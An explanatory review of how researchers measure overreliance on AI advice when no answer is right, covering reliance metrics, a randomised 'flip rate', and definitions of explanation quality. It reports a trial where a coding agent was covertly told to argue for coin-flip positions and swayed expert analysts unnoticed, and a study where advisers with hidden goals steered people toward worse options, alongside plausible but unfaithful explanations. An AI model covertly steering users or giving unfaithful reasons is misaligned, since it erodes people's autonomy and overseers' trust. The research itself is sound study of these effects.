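# Explanation quality in AI advice on subjective tasks, and whether weak explanations reduce overreliance

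## What overreliance means when there is a right answer

People overrely on artificial intelligence (AI) when they follow advice from it that they should have rejected. The advice may be a diagnosis, a credit decision, a sales forecast or a chatbot's opinion on whether to take a job. In most of these settings a person makes the final decision and is expected to catch the system's mistakes, but often does not.

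Many systems also explain their advice by giving reasons for it. These reasons may or may not describe how the system reached its recommendation. A program that screens scans can highlight the region that affected its score, while a chatbot writes an argument that may have little to do with how it computed its answer. An explanation might help people notice bad advice, or it might make bad advice more convincing. Showing people weak explanations, meaning ones that score low on some stated definition of quality, might make them follow later advice less readily. Testing that idea requires a way to tell when people follow advice too readily. Researchers first developed one for tasks with a right answer, and most of the vocabulary still comes from that work.

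### Reliance, trust and the two ways to go wrong

Reliance is what people do with advice, whether they adopt it, move towards it or ignore it. Trust is an attitude, and a person can have one without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still seems the best option. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, go further and say that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance once time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence affect the decision.

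A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's questionnaire answers about relying on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations, and found a correlation of 0.425, which leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained. Self-confidence also influences reliance. In an exploratory analysis of 206 trials from 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who felt surer of their first answer had lower odds of adopting the AI's answer when it differed (odds ratio 0.58).

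On a task with a right answer, the errors are easy to name. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) uses the simplest definitions, in which accepting wrong advice is overreliance, rejecting right advice is underreliance, and everything else is appropriate reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the distinction between overreliance and underreliance to a 1997 typology by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation.

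A single score can improve even when one of the two errors doesn't change. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the format of the advice. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a measurable difference. The gain came from people accepting right advice more often.

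### The two-step experiment

The standard experiment comes from research on human advice, where psychologists call it the judge–advisor system. A participant (the judge) answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance on AI, 20 of which used this design or a longer version.

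The first answer is used to rule out coincidental agreement. Suppose a doctor and an AI system both miss a tumour. The doctor's final diagnosis matches the wrong advice, which counts as overreliance under Vasconcelos and colleagues' definition, even though the doctor would have missed the tumour anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore exclude every case in which the person and the AI initially agree. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) restrict their measures of appropriate reliance in the same way, reasoning that only initial disagreement gives a clear signal.

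Schemmer and colleagues concede that asking participants to answer before they see the advice could make reliance look lower than it is in ordinary use, because someone who has already worked through a problem may anchor on their first answer or be better prepared to dispute the advice. Most people also don't write down their own answer before they look at advice. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore prefer a one-step design, in which the participant sees the task and the advice together and the researcher records only whether the participant's answer matches the advice. This is closer to ordinary use, but the researcher again can't tell whether the participant relied on the advice or would have given the same answer without it.

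### Measures, and which of them need an answer key

The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's advice. The switch fraction is the number of times a person switched from a different first answer to the AI's, usually divided by the number of initial disagreements. Not every paper states the denominator clearly, so comparisons across papers need some care. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, reports only the "proportion of cases" in which participants switched.

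When the answer is a number, researchers can record partial movement with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice. Someone who guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, is told 140 and settles on 110 has moved a quarter of the way, a weight of 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. People moved further when the description of the adviser suggested high quality (0.48) than when it suggested low quality (0.32).

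The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first guess, and when the gap between them is tiny, a trivial revision can produce a huge number. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, therefore dropped gaps below five units and cut the ratios off at 0 and 1 before reporting 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Bailey and colleagues point out that cutting off at 0 biases the average towards finding influence, because it treats people who move away from the advice as having ignored it. Averages also hide differences in how people use advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, note that a mean of 0.3 could come from someone who never compromises, but keeps the first answer 70% of the time and adopts the advice in full the other 30%.

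None of these formulas contains the correct answer. The two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues proposed do:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = refusals of wrong advice / cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

A hypothetical participant, Ana, answers 100 yes-or-no questions. In 40 cases, her first answer is wrong and the AI is right, and she switches in 30 of them, so her RAIR is 30/40 = 0.75. In 20 cases, her first answer is right and the AI is wrong. She keeps her answer in 8, so her RSR is 8/20 = 0.40, and she switches in the other 12, which is overreliance. In the remaining 40 cases, she and the AI agree from the start, and she keeps her answer. Two more hypothetical participants, Ben and Cleo, face the same mix of cases and also switch 42 times each.

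| | Switches to right advice (of 40) | Switches to wrong advice (of 20) | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 12 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Ben | 28 | 14 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cleo | 40 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Ben follows advice 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Cleo almost always follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. Without the answer key, nobody could tell them apart. Schoeffer and colleagues make the same point for the one-step design: if 7 of 10 recommendations are right and a person follows 7, their final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which 7 they follow.

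Ben's row also gives a check on published results, because a person who cannot tell good advice from bad will have an RAIR and an RSR that add up to about 1. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict, and picked the reviews so that the AI was right half the time. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues read the second figure as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But the two figures add up to 101.5%, which means participants switched to right advice in 29.6% of cases and to wrong advice in 28.1%. They seem to have mostly stuck with their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong, which is unsurprising on a task where people alone scored about 55%. When the AI also highlighted the words that had weighed most in its verdict, RAIR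 rose to 38.9% (p = 0.05) and RSR barely moved, at 69.5%. The explanations therefore probably reduced underreliance a little, but they had no detectable effect on overreliance.

Ibrahim and colleagues object that agreement and switching also presume a known right answer. The objection applies to any judgment based on these measures, but not to computing them. A researcher can calculate both, and the weight of advice too, for a choice between two poems. Psychologists often call an average weight of 0.39 too low because averaging two independent estimates usually gives a result closer to the truth. Calling a switch fraction of 0.70 too high requires knowing something about the advice.

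### Four kinds of task that people call subjective

Overreliance is harder to judge when there is no answer key, partly because "subjective" covers several different situations. Bailey and colleagues found that people who knew nothing informative about the adviser moved 55% of the way towards advice on "subjective or uncertain" questions, but only 35% on objective ones. This suggests that overreliance could be a bigger worry where no answer is correct. But the "subjective or uncertain" category includes both stock forecasts and ratings of service providers, and Bailey and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people took less advice on matters of personal taste than on hard factual estimates.

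*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) uses a ranking of 27 tasks by how objective people think they are, taken from earlier work by Castelo and colleagues. The ranking has the same problem. Estimating air traffic ranks as most objective and recommending music as least, as one would expect. But predicting whether an offender will reoffend ranks near the bottom, between writing a news article and composing a song, even though the prediction will turn out true or false.

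Forecasts of this sort are the easiest to separate from the rest, because their right answers eventually become known. Informed people disagree about them, sometimes sharply, but researchers can wait for the outcome and then compute RAIR and RSR as usual.

In matters of taste, such as which film to watch, the only standard is what the person likes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places tasks that draw on people's own backgrounds and beliefs at the most subjective end of a scale, and distinguishes valid disagreement on these tasks from noise caused by careless labelling. Advice on taste can still fail by mispredicting what someone will enjoy, but that does not make it bad advice for everyone.

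Value conflicts are different because other people have a stake in the outcome. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) gave 100 people everyday choices, such as picking scholarship recipients based on race and test scores, or buying from a farmers' market instead of a cheaper chain. On the 22 tasks with categorical answers, agreement measured by Fleiss's kappa was 0.14, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is unanimity. More information would not necessarily resolve such disagreements, since people may accept the same facts but weigh them differently.

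Some analysis has several defensible conclusions rather than one right answer. Experts who assess business proposals judge technical plausibility, novelty, need and the market, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) found that they apply different but reasonable standards, so a single stable expert verdict may not exist. Some conclusions are still plainly bad, such as one that overlooks that a proposal has no customers.

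Real decisions mix these kinds. For example, a member of a funding panel might have to choose between two community projects, a repair workshop for teenagers and a lunch club for older people who live alone. She first favours the lunch club, but changes her vote after an AI system recommends the workshop, explaining that it costs less per participant and that a local school has offered the room for free.

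Some questions in this case have right answers, such as whether the school made the offer, what each project costs per participant, and how many people attend, which will be known in a year. But how much a teenager's afternoon should count against a widower's lunch is a question of value, and two competent assessors could disagree about whether the workshop's budget is realistic. Her vote counts as a switch and raises the agreement fraction, and if she had scored both projects out of 100, a researcher could calculate a weight of advice. RAIR and RSR can't be calculated, though, because nobody can say whether her case belongs among Ana's 40 or Ana's 20. Even an error in the AI's reasons would not settle this, since the workshop might still be a good choice after someone corrected the sum. An experimenter could randomise which project the AI favours and measure how far panel members' votes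 follow (the flip rate). Given a definition of a good explanation, they could instead grade the reasons rather than the choice, but neither method would show which project she should have funded.

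## Measuring deference when no answer is right

A researcher who can't say which project the funding panel should choose can still find out whether the AI's opinion changes the votes. Suppose 200 panel members each choose between the workshop and the lunch club. The AI argues for the workshop with 100 of them, picked at random, and for the lunch club with the other 100. In the group that hears the case for the workshop, 70 people vote for it. In the group that hears the case for the lunch club, 40 vote for the workshop anyway. Chance aside, only the AI's lean (the option it favours) can explain the gap of 30 percentage points. This gap is the flip rate:

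flip rate = P(choose A | AI leans to A) − P(choose A | AI leans to B)

A value of 0 means the AI's lean makes no difference on average, and 1 means everyone chooses whatever the AI favours. The panel's overall preference for the workshop raises both terms, so it cancels out. Participants also see the advice before they answer, which avoids the anchoring problem of the two-step experiment.

### The judgment-calls trial

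In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a trial that used random leans in professional work. It tested a common assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), that when an expert works with an AI agent, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. For the trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (statistical methods for working out what an intervention changed) to analyse a data set with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and make a policy recommendation.

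The data came from a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service for its members. The analysts had to recommend either rolling the service out to all farms or discontinuing it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), but had not defined productivity. The analysts therefore faced four choices before they could make a recommendation, and Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

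- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost;
- compare changes over time between farms that enrolled and farms that did not (difference-in-differences), or compare productivity levels and adjust for other differences between the farms;
- estimate the effect on enrolled farms only, or on the full membership;
- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more.

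Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to push it past the board's threshold, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 explains in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

For each analyst and each of the five decisions (the four choices and the recommendation), a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. A hidden instruction told the agent to argue for that option. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German news site KIberblick, the instruction also required the agent to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the assigned leans, and none guessed.

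Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time across the four analytical decisions. Someone who ignored the agent would match a randomly chosen lean half the time, whatever their own preferences. If the two leans are equally persuasive, people choose option A 86% of the time when the agent leans to A and 14% of the time when it leans to B, so the flip rate is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. If one lean is more persuasive, the flip rate is still 0.72 as long as each lean comes up equally often. For example, 96% and 24% also differ by 72 points, and choices still match the lean 86% of the time.

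The two numbers describe the same behaviour, but the flip rate leaves out coincidental agreement. If nobody picks an option just to defy the agent, the lean determined 72% of the decisions, and in the other 28% the analyst would have made the same choice either way. Half of those choices, or 14% of all decisions, matched the lean by chance, which brings total agreement to 86%.

Herdağdelen and colleagues registered four estimates, all in percentage points:

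| What the lean might change | Estimated effect | p |
|---|---|---|
| The four analytical choices (flip rate) | +72 | < .001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side one has already taken | +53 | < .001 |

The last row is the hardest to explain as indifference. KIberblick reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. The 53-point effect implies that they switched only about 7% of the time when it agreed.

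The results in the two middle rows are not statistically significant. With only one recommendation from each of 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, through the analytical choices that produced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the assigned leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Someone who watched only the final decision would have missed most of the agent's influence.

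The analysts' own accounts were also a poor guide to that influence. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated the agent's talking points when justifying their choices, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on every choice were as confident in their recommendations as the other analysts.

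KIberblick sets out several limits of the trial. It used one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not the subject. Just under a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Herdağdelen and colleagues filed their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. They also told the agent to take a side. An agent without that instruction might argue less forcefully, but it would still have preferences, since an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of runs. IT之家 adds that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, although a sample of 50 people is too small to rule out modest differences.

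Randomly assigning the AI's lean also has limits. The flip rate compares people who got one lean with people who got the other, so it can't show what they would have chosen without an adviser. It describes a group and can't identify which members the AI swayed. Researchers also have to control what the AI argues for and hide this from participants, which is harder to justify when the decision is real. The flip rate also doesn't distinguish someone who weighed a good argument from someone who clicked "accept".

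### Choosing the options

A flip rate can measure deference without an answer key only if neither option is plainly wrong. If one option is bad and the AI argues for it half the time, following that advice is ordinary overreliance. Experimenters can avoid this by building tasks around two good options. Herdağdelen and colleagues asked for two defensible options, meaning that a competent analyst could choose either, though one could still be better than the other. A stricter design would use equally good options, which a researcher might look for by letting people choose without advice and keeping only the pairs that split them evenly. But an even split wouldn't show that anyone was torn, because half the participants might strongly prefer A and the other half B.

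When both options are good, participants are no worse off for following the AI, and a strong explanation can't persuade them simply by pointing to the better choice. But they also have no bad advice to catch. If the flip rate falls after an intervention, that alone can't show whether people are judging the AI's reasons more carefully or have stopped listening to it altogether.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, controlled the quality of the advice instead. Their participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always advised or sometimes abstained, at random. The advice was always objectively appropriate, and nobody received feedback on their choices. Abstention raised acceptance among people who considered themselves expert and tended to lower it among those who did not. Among the self-described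 experts, acceptance also declined over the series, which Wolczynski and colleagues attribute to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice. Because the advice never got worse, the decline can't have been a reaction to its quality. But because the advice was always appropriate, participants were underrelying on the AI every time they rejected it, so the experiment could not measure overreliance.

Researchers can also build a best option into a task. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave 233 people everyday financial and emotional decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three designed to be worse. AI advisers with a hidden goal of promoting a worse option multiplied the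 odds that people preferred it by roughly 5 to 8. Researchers can call this overreliance in the usual sense, but the label depends on the designers' judgment of which options are worse. Few people would dispute that judgment when the worse option is a product that does not exist, but reasonable people might disagree about how bad it is to vent about a friend without reflecting.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) built a value profile for each participant and used it to create three advisers for eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser matched both the decision that the person's values favoured and the reasons behind it, another matched only the decision, and the third matched only the reasons. Participants chose which adviser they would rather ask and how much they would delegate to it, so the experiment did not measure how often they followed advice. But a researcher could use the same profiles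 to define a right answer for each participant, based on their own values, and then calculate RAIR and RSR. The results would depend on how accurate the profiles were, and someone who changed their mind about what mattered after hearing a good argument would be counted as having made a mistake.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some decisions have no right answer when people make them but still have consequences. A researcher could ask people a year later whether they met their goals or regret their choice. This method suits life choices and ethical judgments, where Ibrahim and colleagues argue that deference may matter more because uncritical agreement with an AI can affect a person's well-being, identity and autonomy.

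A good outcome does not show that someone decided well. The panel member may fund the workshop without reading the budget and find it full of teenagers a year later because a rival youth club closed. Or she may study both proposals carefully, fund the lunch club and see its organiser fall ill. If overreliance on the AI were judged by outcomes, the result would depend on her luck.

Regret is also a weak measure because people experience only the option they chose, and they may not notice when an adviser has misled them. In the experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants described the two misaligned advisers as helpful in the financial scenarios, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. Participants gave these ratings soon after the advice, and living with a bad purchase for a year might lower them. Still, a researcher who measured only satisfaction would have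 missed most of the damage.

Random leans can solve part of the problem. Suppose an AI advises people on whether to take a job, with its lean assigned at random and a flip rate of 0.5. A year later, people whose AI leaned towards the job are on average 0.3 points more satisfied on a ten-point scale than people whose AI leaned against it. The lean settled only half the decisions, so taking the job raised satisfaction by an average of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 points among the people whose decisions it settled. This again assumes that nobody defied the AI. The calculation also requires that the lean affect satisfaction only through the choice. With explanations this is doubtful, because an argument for taking a job may also give someone reasons to be content with it later. Even a valid estimate would show only which option turned out better on average, not whether people had good grounds for following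 the advice when they received it.

### Watching how people decide

People's grounds for following advice are easier to judge from the process than from the result. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that measures based on outcomes can't distinguish active, rational reliance from passive compliance. They recorded how 77 people worked with a chatbot on a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses of three seconds or more. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and measured overreliance by how far those errors affected the participants' final work.

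They then grouped similar stretches of activity and found five patterns that correlated with overreliance. People who overrelied little tended to read the task closely at the start and edit text after pasting it. Those who overrelied more tended to skip the careful reading, copy whole sections and keep returning to the chatbot's answers. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions but still accepted the wrong information, so asking questions is not always a sign of independent thought.

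These signs can appear while someone is still working, so software could in principle respond to them before the person decides. But the evidence that they indicate overreliance comes from tasks with planted errors. Liu and colleagues chose those tasks because their outcomes were measurable, and no comparable check exists for a choice between two defensible projects. The conditions may also have encouraged copying, since participants had to use the chatbot and worked under time limits set on the assumption that they would need its help.

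The judgment-calls trial produced similar observations on a task without an answer key. KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, and that in 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. If overreliance is defined by process, the 39% of decisions are the clearest candidates, whichever options the analysts ended up with. But not examining a choice can be sensible, since someone who considers two methods equally good has little reason to spend ten minutes deciding between them.

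### When is deference excessive?

None of these measures shows whether people defer too much. Ibrahim and colleagues give a common definition of overreliance that also covers delegating when delegation is undesirable. That part of the definition applies even when no answer is right, but someone still has to say what makes delegation undesirable.

Following a defensible lean arguably harms nobody. An analyst who counts every farm equally because the agent suggested it has used a respectable method, and a reviewer would find no error in her report. Had she worked alone, she might have chosen just as arbitrarily, for example by doing what her supervisor used to do. The agent may also have saved her from real errors. According to IT之家, 6% of the analyses with AI had serious flaws in method or code, against 55% of those without it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. But 新智元 reports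 that the 11 people who worked without AI had chosen to do so. This weakens the comparison, because they may have differed from the others in skill or effort. The group was also so small that 55% means six people.

The argument is fairly convincing for one analyst making one choice, but much less so when thousands of people consult the same model. Suppose that analysts working alone split evenly on each of the trial's four choices. If the choices are independent, one analyst in 16 would pick a given model's preferred option all four times by chance. If each analyst instead followed a shared default 86% of the time, about 55% (0.86⁴) would do so. The trial used coin flips to spread the agent's leans evenly, but ordinary use has no such randomization, and the agent was highly consistent when it had no assigned lean. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned that shared defaults could create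 a false consensus.

Disagreement among analysts is useful because it shows how much a conclusion depends on choices they could have made differently. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a project in which more than 450 researchers reanalysed the data behind 100 published papers. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, though 74% reached the same conclusion. If all the researchers had taken their analysis choices from one AI model, their results might have agreed closely, and readers would have mistaken the effect of using the same model for evidence that the findings were solid.

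It is less clear how far AI narrows the range in practice. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) describes a paper by Serafin Grundl that gave AI systems and economists the same causal inference tasks. The median estimates were similar, and the AI estimates still varied substantially between runs, although the human estimates included more extreme values. A lean in the method also doesn't always change the conclusion. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a biasing prompt noticeably changed how coding agents designed their analyses. But the number of runs that declared support for the hypothesis rose only from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 out of 20 for Codex, OpenAI's agent, and chance could explain both changes. The farming task was more sensitive because a shift of a few points could move the estimate past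 the board's threshold, so shared leans are likely to do the most damage in close decisions.

Shared defaults can also favour the same people each time. For example, counting every farm equally gives small farms more influence on the result than weighting farms by production does. Both methods are defensible, but each puts someone at a disadvantage. When many analysts choose independently, some reports disadvantage large farms and others disadvantage small ones. When they all accept the same default, their reports keep disadvantaging the same group, even though no single report contains an error.

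The other reply is that people don't notice the biases they pick up from AI. Turner concludes from the trial that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The problem predates AI. An article in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as undergraduates' did, but while the students admitted the influence, the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment. This matters to organisations because, as KIberblick notes, they treat a signature on a recommendation as evidence of independent judgment. If two reviewers have unknowingly picked up the same bias from the same model, the organisation will count their opinions as independent when they are not.

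The trial's figures are weaker evidence of unawareness than they seem. People asked to justify a choice usually give their reasons without saying where they got them, so the 85% who never mentioned the agent may have known where their arguments came from. They may also have been convinced by those arguments, which is an ordinary way to use advice. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the participants were persuaded or just went along with the agent.

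But persuasion does not fully excuse a flip rate of 0.72. The agent made an honest case for whichever option the coin picked, and most analysts would apparently have accepted the opposite case just as readily, so their choice depended on which case they heard. Deference can reasonably be called excessive when a person would have chosen differently after hearing the best case for both options, and the decision was important enough to justify hearing both. This standard can be applied when no answer is right, and it does not count harmless indifference as a fault. It also allows for people who followed the agent because its reasons were good, but to identify them, a researcher must be able to grade the reasons without first deciding which option was better.

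## Choosing a definition of explanation quality

Researchers can define explanation quality in at least six ways. They can assess whether an explanation matches how the system reached its advice, convinces people, is a good argument, lets readers check the advice, or agrees with a reference answer, or they can measure how much it improves readers' decisions. Most of these definitions come from tasks with a right answer, and some do not work without one. An explanation can also be weak under one definition but not another, so people who see "weak explanations" in two different experiments may learn very different lessons.

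The funding panel's choice shows how far apart the definitions are. Both projects ask for £12,000. The repair workshop would take 40 teenagers and the lunch club 30 older people, and the workshop's application includes a letter in which a school offers a free room. An AI system recommends the workshop, and a panel member sees one of these explanations:

- The story: "Imagine a teenager who has always heard that he is good for nothing, handing a neighbour her mended bike. The workshop would give dozens of young people that moment. It deserves the grant."
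- The costing: "For the same £12,000, the workshop would take 40 people and the lunch club 30, which is £300 a head against £400. This depends on the free room in the school's letter. If you want to reach as many people as possible, fund the workshop."
- The disclosure: "Applications that mention young people won more often in past rounds, and the workshop's application mentions them often. This put its score above the lunch club's. Costs played no part."

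Suppose also that engineers have tested the system and found that the recommendation switches to the lunch club when they delete the phrase "young people" from the workshop's application, but stays the same when they change the costs.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning that produced the advice. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The disclosure is faithful, while the costing is plausible but unfaithful because costs had no influence on the recommendation. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that this combination may be the worst case when, for example, a judge sees a prediction that someone will reoffend and believes the explanation shows how the model arrived at it.

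People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need an explanation, so Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings measure plausibility instead. Better decisions by users don't demonstrate faithfulness either. As a counterexample, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing and would therefore make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

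To measure faithfulness, researchers need access to the system. In an erasure test, they delete the parts of the input that the explanation presents as important and see whether the output changes, as the engineers did with "young people". They can also check whether the system gives similar explanations for similar inputs and decisions. These tests rely on assumptions that models rarely satisfy in full, for example that each part of the input contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness rather than declare a method faithful or unfaithful.

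These tests can be run without knowing the correct answer. Jacovi and Goldberg even advise researchers not to use correct answers in them, since an explanation of a wrong prediction can still be faithful. The definition therefore works as well for the funding panel as for a tumour scan. But it doesn't measure how good the reasons are. The disclosure is accurate even though the reason it gives is a bad one for funding anything, and a chatbot could give excellent reasons that it found only after settling on its answer.

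Faithfulness and plausibility may still be correlated in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them on two data sets, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to score plausibility, but urged caution because the sample was small.

### Persuasiveness and satisfaction

Researchers can measure persuasiveness by checking whether people change their minds, and satisfaction by asking them what they thought of the explanation. Both measures need only participants, so researchers can use them on any task. The story would probably score highest on both, and the disclosure lowest.

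But a bad reason can persuade. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a later paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, calls an explanation plausible if it is convincing, whether or not the model was correct or the explanation faithful, and says that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue. Satisfaction has the same weakness. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations raised their ratings of how well the model had justified its answers, and also made them rely more on its wrong answers.

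More specific questions help somewhat. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no established, validated framework for grading advice on self-discipline, so they wrote six statements of their own. Teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others experienced in giving advice rated how far they agreed that each reply was likely to be effective, clear and thorough, supportive, tailored to the person, and more concerned with pleasing than with being objective, and that they would ask the same source again. These ratings cover more than a single satisfaction score, but they still record perceptions. GPT-4o scored better than its successor GPT-5 on every statement except the one about pleasing people, and small changes in how Kumar and colleagues asked about preference altered the ranking of the models.

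### Argument quality

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a strong argument is one that wins over its audience or one that ought to. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, separate these ideas in a taxonomy with three main dimensions:

- An argument has cogency if its premises are acceptable, bear on the conclusion, and together give enough support for it.
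- It has effectiveness if it persuades the target audience. Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style and good arrangement all contribute.
- It has reasonableness if it helps to resolve the issue in a way that the audience can accept, which includes answering the objections that one could expect.

*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) calls this the most commonly adopted taxonomy in the field. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) has language models compare arguments in pairs on the same three dimensions.

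Effectiveness is the same as persuasiveness, but cogency is a new criterion that suits subjective tasks. An argument is cogent if its premises are rationally worthy of belief and make its conclusion reasonable. This is a weaker standard than soundness in formal logic, which requires true premises and a conclusion that must follow from them. Wachsmuth and colleagues use acceptability instead of truth because the truth is often unclear. A researcher can therefore assess cogency with the text, a rater and an intended audience, without a correct answer.

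The costing is the most cogent of the three explanations. Its figures are relevant, and sufficient for someone who wants to reach as many people as possible. The story has a relevant premise, since a teenager's pride is a real benefit. But it gives little reason to prefer the workshop, because one could write an equally touching scene about the lunch club. The disclosure lacks relevance, because a phrase that was common in past winners does not make a project worth funding.

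All three do badly on reasonableness because none answers the obvious objection that older people who live alone may need the money more. The costing comes closest, because the words "if you want to reach as many people as possible" at least show where someone could disagree. Such omissions are normal. Wachsmuth and colleagues had experts score 304 argumentative texts, and only one received the top majority score for rebutting counterarguments. The scores for cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81, so raters may struggle to tell a good argument from a persuasive one.

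In *The Shift from Logic to Dialectic in Argumentation Theory*, Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025) argue that even cogency depends on the audience. An "organic" sticker on an orange is a decent reason to expect less pesticide on it, but not for a shopper who thinks the food industry always lies. They would therefore remove acceptability from the logical dimension. They also would not score an isolated argument on reasonableness, because that requires an audience and usually an opposing case. A funding panel supplies both, but its members may value different things. The costing is sufficient support only for members who want to maximise the number of people served, and a member who cares most about need could fairly call the same explanation insufficient.

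### Verifiability

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them check the advice. In its main example, finding out whether there is a route through a maze can take a long search, but if the AI draws one, a person can trace it in seconds and catch any mistake. Highlighted words in a film review don't let a person check whether the AI has judged the reviewer's opinion correctly, because a reviewer can praise the special effects and still hate the film.

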